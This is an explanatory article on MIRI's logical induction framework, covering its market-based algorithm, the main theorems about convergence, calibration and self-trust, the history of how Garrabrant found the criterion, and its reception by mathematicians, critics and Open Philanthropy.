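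LIA can withstand every polynomial-time strategy, including those with useful theorems written into them, because it has two advantages. It can spend far longer computing each day's prices than any trader can spend computing its orders, and it receives the traders' complete formulas before it sets the prices. This is why the framework asks traders for formulas instead of finished orders. A trader who could see the prices first and then place any order it liked could profit at every price, as the trader does with χ.

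The proof depends very little on the traders running in polynomial time. It essentially requires that a program can list the traders and calculate their strategies, and that those strategies are continuous. The same construction would work for linear-time traders, or for any other class that meets these conditions.

### How a new proof moves the prices

MarketMaker limits the firm's gains in every world, including worlds that contradict what has been proved, so it does not use the deductive process. Proofs enter LIA only through Budgeter, which excludes the worlds they rule out when it calculates how much money each trader has left. When a sentence is proved, its price therefore moves toward a dollar because traders who bet against it run out of money, not because LIA automatically sets the price when the proof arrives.

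The toy market can show how this happens if we give its two traders budgets and ignore the firm's weights. Suppose the deductive process lists φ on the day the traders begin, and both use the same formulas every day. The price is 50 cents on the first day, even though φ is proved. The second trader sells 0.3 shares each day and loses 15 cents each time, because a share is worth $1 in every remaining world. With a budget of $3, it lasts 20 days. Then Budgeter cancels its orders, and the price jumps to 80 cents, where the first trader stops buying.

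The price stays there until somebody bids more. If a new trader arrives who buys 1 − p shares at price p, the price rises to 90 cents. The first trader then sells a tenth of a share each day and loses a cent each time. With its $1 budget and $3 of earlier winnings, it can keep doing this for 400 days. After that, only the new trader is left and the price reaches a dollar. A trader who has been right in the past can therefore influence prices for longer, even on a question where it is now wrong.

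If φ is never settled, Budgeter assesses each trader in the world that is worst for that trader. It values the first trader's bets as if φ were false and the second trader's as if φ were true, so both accounts shrink and neither trader can keep adding to its bet forever. A trader with a limited budget does better to bet on questions that the deductive process will settle, or on combinations like "φ or ψ" where a proof guarantees the value of the whole holding.

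### Every logical inductor as a market

Other programs that work quite differently from LIA could also meet the criterion. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a later post, argues that any prices that meet the criterion are the prices of some market in which all the polynomial-time traders take part. The argument starts with a single trader T and any sequence of prices, then adds a second trader M that always does the opposite of T. Their orders cancel at every price, so the given prices clear the market.

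Budgets prevent this from working for foolish prices, because M loses whatever T gains. If T exploits the prices, M's losses grow without limit and M goes bankrupt, however large its budget. If T does not exploit them, T's gains are bounded above, so M can cover its losses from a finite budget and keep trading forever. The same reasoning applies when T stands for all the polynomial-time traders together, as long as their budgets add up to a finite amount.

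A reader points out in a comment on the post that LIA itself is not quite a market in this sense, since MarketMaker faces one combined trader and nobody takes the other side. The toy market, where one trader's purchase is another's sale, is closer to the post's picture. The result concerns only the prices, and a logical inductor need not simulate any traders to produce them. The result still describes the whole class of logical inductors. Two of them can differ only in how budgets are shared out and in how M, the trader who makes up the rest of the market, behaves.

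## What logical inductors provably do, and which goals they miss

The logical induction criterion only rules out traders who make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues derive nearly fifty theorems from the criterion about what a logical inductor believes. Their basic argument is that a trader can make money from any pattern that a program can find efficiently but the prices don't reflect. To prove that logical inductors have some property, they suppose that a market lacks it and construct a trader who would exploit the flaw. The theorems therefore apply to every logical inductor, not just to LIA.

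### Why prices settle down

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence φ converges. As n grows, Pₙ(φ) approaches some limit, written P∞(φ).

Suppose the price did not converge. Then, for some p and some ε > 0, it would fall below p infinitely often and rise above p + ε infinitely often. Say these levels are 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, but its orders have to vary continuously with the price, and it must not risk more and more money on each round. The following rule meets both conditions, where H is the fraction of a share the trader already owns.

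- At 40 cents or less, it buys 1 − H shares, which brings its holding to exactly one share.
- Between 40 and 45 cents, it buys a part of that amount, which shrinks steadily to nothing at 45 cents.
- Between 45 and 55 cents, it does not trade.
- Between 55 and 60 cents, it sells a part of its holding, and at 60 cents or more it sells everything.

To see that this trader gets rich, compare each trade with a price of 50 cents. It always buys at least 5 cents below that price and always sells at least 5 cents above it. Let V be the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far. Its cash in dollars is then

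cash ≥ 0.05 × V − 0.50 × H ≥ 0.05 × V − 0.50,

where the 50 cents allow for the share it may still hold. Whenever the price falls below 40 cents, the trader ends the day with one share, and whenever the price rises above 60 cents, it ends the day with none. Both happen infinitely often, so V grows without limit, and so does the cash. A share is never worth less than nothing, so the trader's net worth is at least its cash in every world. It can never lose more than 50 cents, and its gains have no limit. This is exploitation, which the criterion forbids, so the price must converge.

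The trader is also efficient, because its strategy for day n consists of n copies of the same short formula. The levels 40 and 60 are written into its program. Nobody needs to know the right levels in advance, since the criterion covers every efficient program. For the same reason, the proof shows that the price has a limit but not when it will get close to it.

### Coherence in the limit

The limiting prices are coherent. P∞(φ) is 1 if the axioms prove φ and 0 if they refute it, and P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

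Suppose φ is a theorem but its price converges to 90 cents. From some day s onwards, the deductive process has settled φ and the price stays below 95 cents. A trader with s written into its program can buy one share a day from then on and gain at least 5 cents on each without risk. If the rule for "φ or ψ" fails, a trader can buy the cheaper side and sell the other, for example by buying "φ or ψ" and selling φ and ψ separately. The holdings cancel in every world, and the trader keeps the difference in price.

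LIA reaches this state without any built-in understanding of arithmetic. If we number the basic sentences of the language, the deductive process supplies only facts such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". Garrabrant and colleagues conclude in their talk slides that a reasoner can avoid exploitation without hard-coded coherence, because a good enough procedure for balancing bets will learn to mimic the deductive rules that settle them.

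Coherence in the limit is a modest result by itself, since Demski's algorithm already had it in 2012. The more important theorems are about the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to statements before they are proved or disproved.

### Believing theorems before their proofs appear

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction is

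Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

If the axioms refute every sentence on the list, the prices go to 0 instead.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Any single case can be proved by running the program and recording the result. But the runs may get longer very quickly, so that the deductive process needs 1 day for the first input, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down for every n, so a logical inductor learns to give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n, further and further ahead of the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and came to trust later ones.

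The proof uses a trader that waits for a day when the price of φₙ is below 1 − ε, buys one share, and makes no more trades until the deductive process lists φₙ. Then it starts again. It never risks more than a dollar and gains at least ε each time, so the price can be that low only finitely often.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences are also efficient lists, so a logical inductor eventually learns to believe two new sentences a day. The same argument works for any polynomial speed. A further theorem shows the beliefs then stay close to 1. However, this head start is measured in days, which have no fixed length, so it may not save computing time. Provability induction also sets no limit on how many sentences the inductor gets wrong before it learns the pattern.

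Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences whose truth they cannot yet determine. The program above outputs 0, 1, or 2 on input n, so exactly one of the three claims about its output is true. On day n, the prices of these claims add up to nearly a dollar, even if nobody can say which one is true. If the total stayed above a dollar, a trader could sell one share of each, wait for the run to finish, and keep the excess. The general theorem covers every linear relation that a program can write out efficiently. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the inductor learns to give the seven sentences probabilities that add up to about 3. New evidence may change the individual probabilities, but their total stays close to 3.

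### Frequencies, when nothing better is available

Many sentences are not in any list of theorems that a program can write out. For example, let φₙ be "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that no trader can compute these digits in time. About a tenth of the sentences should be true, but it is hard to tell which.

To make "hard to tell" precise, Garrabrant and colleagues consider all the ways in which a trader could select sentences from the list. A selection gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. They may depend continuously on the market's prices. Let Thm(φᵢ) be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient selection,

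(w₁Thm(φ₁) + … + wₙThm(φₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) then converges to p. So if no efficient method can select digits among which 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten, a logical inductor learns to give each φₙ a probability of about 10 per cent on day n. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the probability of the sentence about it moves towards 0 or 1.

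Suppose instead that the price kept falling below p − ε. A trader could buy at those times, while never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. Its purchases are an efficient selection from the list, so a fraction p of them will pay out, and it will gain about ε per share. Fully checking which old bets are still unsettled might take too long, so on day n the trader runs the check for only n steps and treats a sentence as unsettled if it has no answer by then. This can delay a purchase, but it keeps the trader within its limit on unsettled bets.

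Provability induction is a special case of learning pseudorandom frequencies. Any selection from a list of theorems contains only true sentences, so the list is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

The theorem about digits establishes what a logical inductor would believe if the digits of pi are unpredictable, but not that they are unpredictable. If an efficient method for predicting them exists, some trader uses it and would profit from a price stuck at 10 per cent.

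The theorems on relations between sentences imply the property that MIRI called inductive coherence. The theorem on frequencies covers the other half of MIRI's earlier work, so both halves now follow from a single criterion.

### Calibration and its conditions

A well-calibrated reasoner is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent sure. Calibration can be the wrong test of good judgement about mathematical claims. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to a distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give every sentence 50 per cent. But each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of a block, either at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far are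 true, or at most about 10 per cent are. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time, even though 50 per cent was the right probability to give each sentence.

The calibration theorem's guarantee therefore depends on whether the proportion of true sentences converges. The theorem concerns an efficiently generated list of sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove, and specifically those whose price on their own day is between a and b. If there are infinitely many of these and the proportion that are true converges, its limit is between a and b. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

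Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80 per cent predictions come true too rarely can add a few certainties to them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, that there is no lasting bias on any efficient selection. The average error is

(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Thm(φₙ))) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

On a selected sequence of sentences, the average difference between a logical inductor's probabilities and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If this average converges, it converges to zero. It is certain to converge if a polynomial-time program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up.

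Fast answers matter because a trader who bets against a bias must limit its possible losses, so it can have only a few unsettled bets at a time. If a billion answers depend on the same digit, the trader cannot rely on its wins and losses averaging out. In their slides, the researchers list calibration among things that are less necessary than one might think. A gambler who wants to avoid exploitation seems to need calibration only on bets that are settled quickly enough, though the researchers were still studying this.

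Even so, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of 50 per cent to the sentences in the blocks if the digits are unpredictable. A more general version of the frequency theorem considers only selections spread out enough that earlier answers arrive between bets. On such selections, the blocks behave like tosses of a fair coin.

### Sentences that the axioms leave open

If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, then 0 < P∞(φ) < 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. If the price of such a sentence went to zero, a trader with one dollar could spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. Since φ remains true in some world, the trader's holdings could be worth a dollar per share, and the number of shares grows without limit. By the same argument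 with sales, the price cannot go to a dollar.

This property holds only in the limit. On any given day, a logical inductor can assign probability 1 to a sentence without proof, as long as it corrects this later.

Two refinements put limits on how sceptical the inductor can be. The first concerns theories with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians call ZFC. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent probability of 50 per cent, it would give zero to all of them being true together. A logical inductor whose own axioms leave the meaning of set membership open does better. There is a constant ε > 0 such that, for every n, the first n axioms of ZFC are all true with a limiting probability of at least ε, provided that ZFC is consistent. The second refinement relates the lowest possible probability to simplicity. If the axioms do not refute φ, then

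P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where C is a fixed positive constant and κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. A sentence that takes 20 more bits to describe can have a probability about a million times lower.

Non-dogmatism also explains how a logical inductor reasons about the consistency of its axioms. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone refuted it would do just as well on this task. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that a program can list efficiently, even if their shortest contradictions are extremely long.

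The axioms do not settle the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1, even though the probability of each of its instances goes to 1. This violates Gaifman's rule about general claims. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the deductive process never provides evidence against non-standard numbers, which are extra objects that satisfy the axioms without being ordinary whole numbers. One of them could stand for a "proof" of a contradiction.

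### Learning from new axioms and from data

A logical inductor can also take on new assumptions. As in ordinary probability theory, Pₙ(φ | ψ), the probability of φ given ψ, is Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ) / Pₙ(ψ). Early on, this ratio can exceed 100 per cent, so the definition caps it there. For example, an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for these sentences might give φ ∧ ψ 12 per cent and ψ only 1 per cent, a ratio of 1,200 per cent. If the axioms are consistent with ψ, the capped conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the axioms together with ψ. To bet on φ given ψ, a trader can buy one share of φ ∧ ψ and sell Pₙ(φ | ψ) shares of ψ. When the cap does not apply, this costs nothing, and it pays nothing if ψ is false. A trader who could exploit the conditional probabilities could therefore exploit the original ones too.

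Desideratum 8 asks for a comparison with Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It considers every computable hypothesis about the sequence, gives more weight to simpler ones, and shifts the weight towards those that predict well. It does as well as any computable predictor, apart from a limited amount of error, but no program can compute it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a predictor of this kind as one that combines a pool of predictors, including itself. For any two of the method's many versions, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

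Let M(σ) be the probability that one such predictor gives to a finite string σ. To get predictions from a logical inductor, one adds symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to its language, each of which can be true or false and about which the axioms are silent. P∞(01101) is then the limiting price of "b₂, b₃ and b₅ are true, and b₁ and b₄ are false". The theorem is that for some constant C > 0 and every string σ,

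P∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

Since C does not depend on the length of the string, the inductor's disadvantage stays bounded as the string gets longer. If the inductor is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole observed sequence, and C is one in a thousand, its score is at most about 10 bits worse than M's.

The proof uses a trader that buys shares in strings priced far below the weight M gives them. The trader can find these strings because a program can approximate M from below. It spends only a limited sum in total. Averaged using M's weights, its shares are worth far more than they cost, so they must pay out a great deal in at least one world.

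The inductor's limit, P∞, is even strictly better than M in one respect, because it gives a positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives this set zero. But the inductor only approaches P∞ and never reaches it, and no program can compute either P∞ or M.

### Knowing its own beliefs

Some sentences are about the inductor's own prices, such as "today's price of φₙ is above 70 cents". The introspection theorem covers claims that the price is between a and b, for any efficient list of sentences φₙ. There is a margin δₙ and an error εₙ, both of which shrink to zero, such that

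- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

The proof uses a trader that can see the price of φₙ and trade a claim about that price at the same time. If φₙ costs 80 cents and the claim "φₙ costs more than 70 cents" is cheap, the trader buys the claim and waits for the deductive process to check the computation of the price.

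The theorem gives no guarantee when the price is within δₙ of the edge of the range. This exception allows for sentences that refer to their own price, because the inductor's prices for them converge to the threshold.

### Trusting its later beliefs

A logical inductor also has beliefs about what it will believe later. Let f(n) be some day after n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, and let Eₙ stand for an expectation on day n, the average of the values that a quantity might have, weighted by that day's probabilities. For any efficient list of sentences,

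Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)) → 0.

In other words, the inductor does not expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction. If it can predict that it will give φₙ 90 per cent on day f(n), it learns to give it 90 per cent now. If it gave φₙ less now, for example, a trader could buy φₙ and sell, at a higher price, a contract that pays whatever φₙ costs on day f(n). On that day the trader could sell φₙ for exactly the sum it owed, and keep the difference between the two original prices.

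A reasoner can expect its future beliefs to average out to its current ones without trusting itself. The shorter account of the work describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50 per cent and is certain that tomorrow it will learn whether φ is true but react insanely, giving φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average of tomorrow's possible beliefs is 50 per cent, the same as today's, yet the reasoner plainly does not trust itself.

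A reasoner who does trust itself should satisfy something like

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If someone told such a reasoner that it would later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, it would generally become at least 95 per cent sure now. This simple version of the rule has justified exceptions. For example, let χ be the sentence "my later probability for χ will be below p". If the reasoner learns that its later probability for χ will be above p, it can conclude that χ is false, so its present probability should be about zero. Its later self could not draw this conclusion because it lacked this exact information about its own beliefs.

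Logical inductors satisfy a version with a blurred threshold. Let I be a quantity that is 0 when the later price is at most p, 1 when the price is above p + δ, and in between rises steadily from 0 to 1. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Then, for late members of any efficient list,

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I), apart from an error that goes to zero.

Dividing both sides by Eₙ(I) gives the simple rule, except that "later probability above p" becomes "later probability roughly above p". The inductor's current probabilities can still disagree with its later ones on paradoxical sentences. Given that such a sentence's later probability will be exactly at the threshold of 50 per cent, the inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, but given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent, it assigns about 50 per cent.

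### What this has to do with Gödel

A consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot have the corresponding kind of trust in its own proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues express this trust as the requirement that the theory prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" for each sentence φ. If φ is 0 = 1, the theory would have to prove "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since it also proves that 0 is not 1, it could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such theory can prove its own consistency.

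The self-trust theorem is compatible with Gödel's because it replaces proof with high probability, gives the inductor only imprecise information about its later beliefs, and allows errors that disappear in the limit. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic still never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the theorem shows that a reasoner can expect its own conclusions to be reliable without paradox, even when it reached them by induction rather than proof.

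The theorem is about what the inductor expects of itself, and does not imply that its later belief about any particular sentence will be correct. It also applies only to later days of the same computation. MIRI was worried about a system that builds a successor, which may be a different program with different aims. The system would have to judge that successor by its actions as well as its beliefs. A theorem about probabilities does not settle whether the system should trust its successor.

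### The tally of the 17 desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues count desiderata 1 to 12 as met. They designed the algorithm for only two of these, and they regard the fact that the other ten followed as evidence for the criterion, much as the laws of probability follow from the Dutch book argument. This evidence has some force even though they compiled the list themselves, because many of the items come from earlier writers who knew nothing of markets in sentences. But they concede that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets some of the desiderata, since several guarantees hold only in the limit or have errors that shrink slowly. For instance, approximate coherence at finite times applies to the late members of an efficient list, so the probabilities of two given sentences may not yet fit together. No algorithm can compute, for every theorem, how long a logical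 inductor will take to become nearly certain of it.

Logical inductors cannot satisfy desideratum 13, Gaifman's rule, because Sawin and Demski's theorem rules it out for any computable method that is non-dogmatic and at least weakly coherent.

The algorithm also fails desiderata 14 and 15, because it is far too slow to use and nobody can direct it toward a particular question. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make LIA focus on sentences that bear on it. LIA adds traders each day without selecting which sentences to work on. The researchers speculate that a separate program might use a logical inductor to identify facts that are likely to be related, but they did not develop this idea.

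"Logical Induction" calls the two remaining cases "interesting but unclear". Desideratum 16 asks for sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the proof in 1994, logic alone permits any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. A logical inductor has to take the possibility seriously until the proof arrives, so its conditional probabilities before then may well be reasonable. But its probability that Fermat's last theorem is false converges to zero, and none of the paper's theorems guarantees anything about probabilities conditional on that.

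Logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence (desideratum 17) only in a weak sense. They get better at finding patterns in facts they already have, and a newly added trader can gain influence by fitting those patterns. A full solution would also explain how a scientist like Einstein comes up with a new theory. LIA doesn't explain this, because it finds its "theories" by enumerating all polynomial-time strategies.

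For these reasons the researchers called logical induction a "partial solution" and their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that introduces mathematicians to the field, similarly presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

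## The view that the problem was solved and that the mathematical approach works

In their papers, the five researchers called logical induction a "partial solution", but one of them, Andrew Critch, used the word "solved" in a talk on 6 August 2016, some weeks before the paper came out. The talk was at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and its title included the words "progress in AI alignment". In the last part of the slides, by Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch reports not having expected to see logical induction solved in this way for at least a decade.

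Critch concluded that breaking unsettled philosophical questions down into mathematics and computer science, and then "grinding through them", was more fruitful than Critch had thought. Critch also concluded that this approach might work on other alignment problems that had seemed out of reach, such as decision theory and logical counterfactuals. Logical counterfactuals concern what would have happened if a program had given an output that it provably does not give.

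Critch spoke more cautiously on 15 September at a MIRI seminar for graduate students. In the slides, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the remark about fruitfulness with a wish that more theoreticians would try the method. They had written in August that their model can be used to refine game theory and economics for artificial agents, but in September they wrote that such models "could help" researchers in those fields ask more relevant questions.

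### The case for calling it solved

Statisticians and philosophers had worked on the problem since at least 1950 without settling what to believe about a mathematical claim before it is proved. MIRI took up the problem for its work on alignment. Less than two years after MIRI's agenda listed it as open, a small team had stated a one-sentence condition and proved that a program can meet it.

The August slides explain why this matters for alignment. Researchers can't inspect a highly capable AI system before it exists, so they have to describe it by what it would be good at. A system that is good at choosing actions should roughly obey the theory of rational choice, and one that is good at learning from evidence should roughly obey probability theory. For a system that is good at thinking with limited computing power, the slides show question marks in place of a theory, which logical induction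 was meant to supply.

Supporters can also point to results that many people would have thought impossible. Critch's list of things "more feasible than one might think" includes a reasoner that trusts itself without paradox, and learning that outpaces proof by a margin no program can compute. Nate Soares gives another example in *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the result. No program can decide in general whether other programs will halt, but this seldom hinders programmers. A logical inductor behaves much as they do. If a list of programs that halt can be generated quickly, the inductor learns, about as fast as the list grows, to expect each one to halt. If programs run forever but no proof of this exists, it learns not to expect them to halt soon.

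A comparison with the Dutch book argument is central to this view. Like the logical induction criterion, that argument derives many results from one demand about bets. In the shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say this gives them reason to believe the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts.

The comparison is incomplete, as a table in the slides shows. For each of three theories, the table gives the ideal agent, the minimal conditions it must satisfy, the arguments for wanting it and the evidence that it is feasible. The conditions for rational choice and probability theory are short sets of axioms, but the entry for logical uncertainty is three question marks. Anyone can check a small set of probabilities against the axioms of probability, but a reasoner has no comparable list of rules for checking whether today's prices are acceptable.

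Soares hoped that the result would open up questions in metamathematics, game theory and decision theory that had "long seemed intractable", and was "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with value alignment. He gave the example of an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. If a person makes a losing move in chess, the system should not conclude that the person wanted to lose. It needs a model of someone who knows the rules but has not worked out all their consequences, and logical induction might supply one. Soares also thought that the theory could lead to practical methods, as he believed Solomonoff's uncomputable theory had led to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and work well in practice. The 2016 paper did not show that logical induction would do any of these things.

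### How Garrabrant found the criterion

Scott Garrabrant describes the discovery in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In 2013, Garrabrant had an idea for assigning probabilities to the possible completions of a theory and mentioned it to Abram Demski, a smart acquaintance from a local meet-up. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. He replied that the idea was either wrong or equivalent to his own, and Garrabrant later agreed that Demski's was better. In April 2014, they started a small group to work on logical uncertainty, and that August they visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a distant digit is 0.

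Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed the Benford test. The group failed to pass it for about six months. In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, but thought it "really hacky and ugly", and became a contractor for MIRI to write it up. Garrabrant then noticed that the algorithm's probability for a single sentence might never converge. The probabilities in Demski's method did converge, but it could not learn frequencies as Garrabrant's algorithm could. Garrabrant set out to find one algorithm that did both, partly in the hope that the harder task would force a less ugly solution.

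Several partial results followed. In July 2015, Garrabrant defined inductive coherence as an intermediate step, and Benya Fallenstein found an algorithm for it a couple of months later. By November, Garrabrant had a cleaner way to pass the Benford test using "sleeping experts", which are hypotheses that each give probabilities on some days and abstain on others.

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that both goals, passing the Benford test and being coherent in the limit, were special cases of one property. The property is that a gambler who starts with a finite sum, sees the probabilities every day and bets only when it wants to cannot win an infinite amount. Probabilities with this property must meet both goals, because one kind of gambler profits from a failure of the first and another from a failure of the second. Jessica Taylor pointed out that the gamblers' bets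 could be required to vary continuously with the probabilities, a technique MIRI already used in its work on self-reference. Garrabrant and Taylor proved the main result that same day. The team spent the next six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time was unsure whether to make it public.

This history affects how strongly the list of desiderata supports the criterion. Ten of them followed from a design aimed at two others. But Garrabrant had been looking for coherence in the limit and the learning of frequencies for most of a year, and had defined inductive coherence along the way. The betting condition attracted Garrabrant because it gave the first two, so their presence among its consequences is unsurprising. The properties Garrabrant had not been looking for, including calibration, self-trust and the comparison with Solomonoff induction, are better evidence. Garrabrant recalls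 that the first algorithm to achieve both goals already had "basically all the properties" in the final paper.

The proportion of desiderata met does not seem to depend much on how the researchers drew up the list. By the paper's assessment, logical inductors meet nine of the 13 desiderata in the slides (69 per cent) and 12 of the 17 in the paper (71 per cent).

The story also supports Critch's first lesson. Garrabrant turned a vague question into small tests that an algorithm could pass or fail, and the decisive idea came from trying to pass two of them at once. But this is only one case, and Garrabrant says that meeting Demski was very lucky. The techniques also had precedents outside MIRI. Sleeping experts came from machine learning research, and defensive forecasting was already a method for choosing probabilities for ordinary events so that a continuous betting strategy could not profit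 from them.

### Early readers

Qiaochu Yuan wrote about the paper at the n-Category Café, a group blog read by mathematicians and philosophers, within days of its release, on 19 September 2016. Yuan was "excited about this circle of ideas" and speculated that they might help explain the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use, such as Boklan and Conway's argument that nobody will find any more Fermat primes.

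David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, asked in the comments whether the theory captured what makes a conjecture believable. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but it persuaded experts of both. Corfield thought mathematicians form such beliefs largely by seeing analogies.

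Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. Suppose a program can quickly write out two lists of hard sentences, and the nth sentence on one is usually true exactly when the nth on the other is. The inductor's probabilities for the paired sentences will then approach each other, except where there is a reason to distinguish them. Benson-Tilsen added that if mathematicians use some mental procedure to make good leaps, a polynomial-time program can presumably use it too, and a trader running that program would force the prices to be at least as accurate. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies fit into matched lists, but found the answer interesting "at least philosophically". LIA's list would include such a trader, but no theorem bounds how long it would take to influence the prices.

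Other well-known mathematicians joined in, mostly to suggest related ideas. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by Boaz Barak for a Bayesian version of complexity theory, which did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality. Their comments show interest in the problem but are not assessments of the solution.

The best-known endorsement came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation. In a news round-up, *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) called the work a "major 130-page paper" and hoped it would get "the attention it deserves" from mathematicians, logicians, economists and others. He gave it one paragraph, which he said could not do the work justice.

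The physicist Matt Leifer objected in a comment on the post that logical omniscience "was never a real problem in the first place". In Leifer's view, the Dutch book argument only requires people to refuse bets that they *believe* are certain to lose, so a mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can bet on it without being irrational. Similarly, someone who thinks that no car is both red and green should add the probabilities of red and green to get the probability that a car is either, until they see a red car with green stripes. On this view, people need to follow the laws of probability only as far as they accept the logic behind them.

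Benson-Tilsen replied that Leifer's rule was close to Hacking's 1967 proposal and had the same weakness. The rule penalises reasoners only for contradicting what they already know, so it gives them no incentive to find out more. This is a good answer, because Leifer's rule allows a probability of 50 per cent that a distant digit of pi is a 7 as readily as it allows 10 per cent, and explaining why 10 per cent is better was a large part of the original task.

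But a month after the paper's publication, Benson-Tilsen, one of its authors, did not consider the problem closed. He described the paper's contribution as a "candidate criterion" and conceded that it "does not seem particularly Bayesian". He hoped that somebody would one day solve the problem completely within Bayesian probability theory, perhaps with an easily computed starting assignment of probabilities that reasoners then update on the results of longer computations.

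### A sceptic, a grant and two bets

Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within the effective altruism movement, was unimpressed by the early praise. In a 2016 exchange with MIRI's staff on the movement's online forum, Lewis said the people blogging about the result were former staff or already in MIRI's sphere of influence. This was partly right, since Yuan had done an unpaid internship at MIRI in 2013 and had sometimes tutored its staff for pay. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms, and Lewis apologised for any overstatement. Lewis thought that if the result was as good as MIRI hoped, it would win over academics without such ties.

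Lewis also made an even-odds bet with Carl Shulman on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable than its last. The loser would give $1,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research.

In the autumn of 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. It gave two main reasons. The first was a "very positive review" of the work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers, and the machine learning community generally, considered the reviewer outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of this standing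 who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

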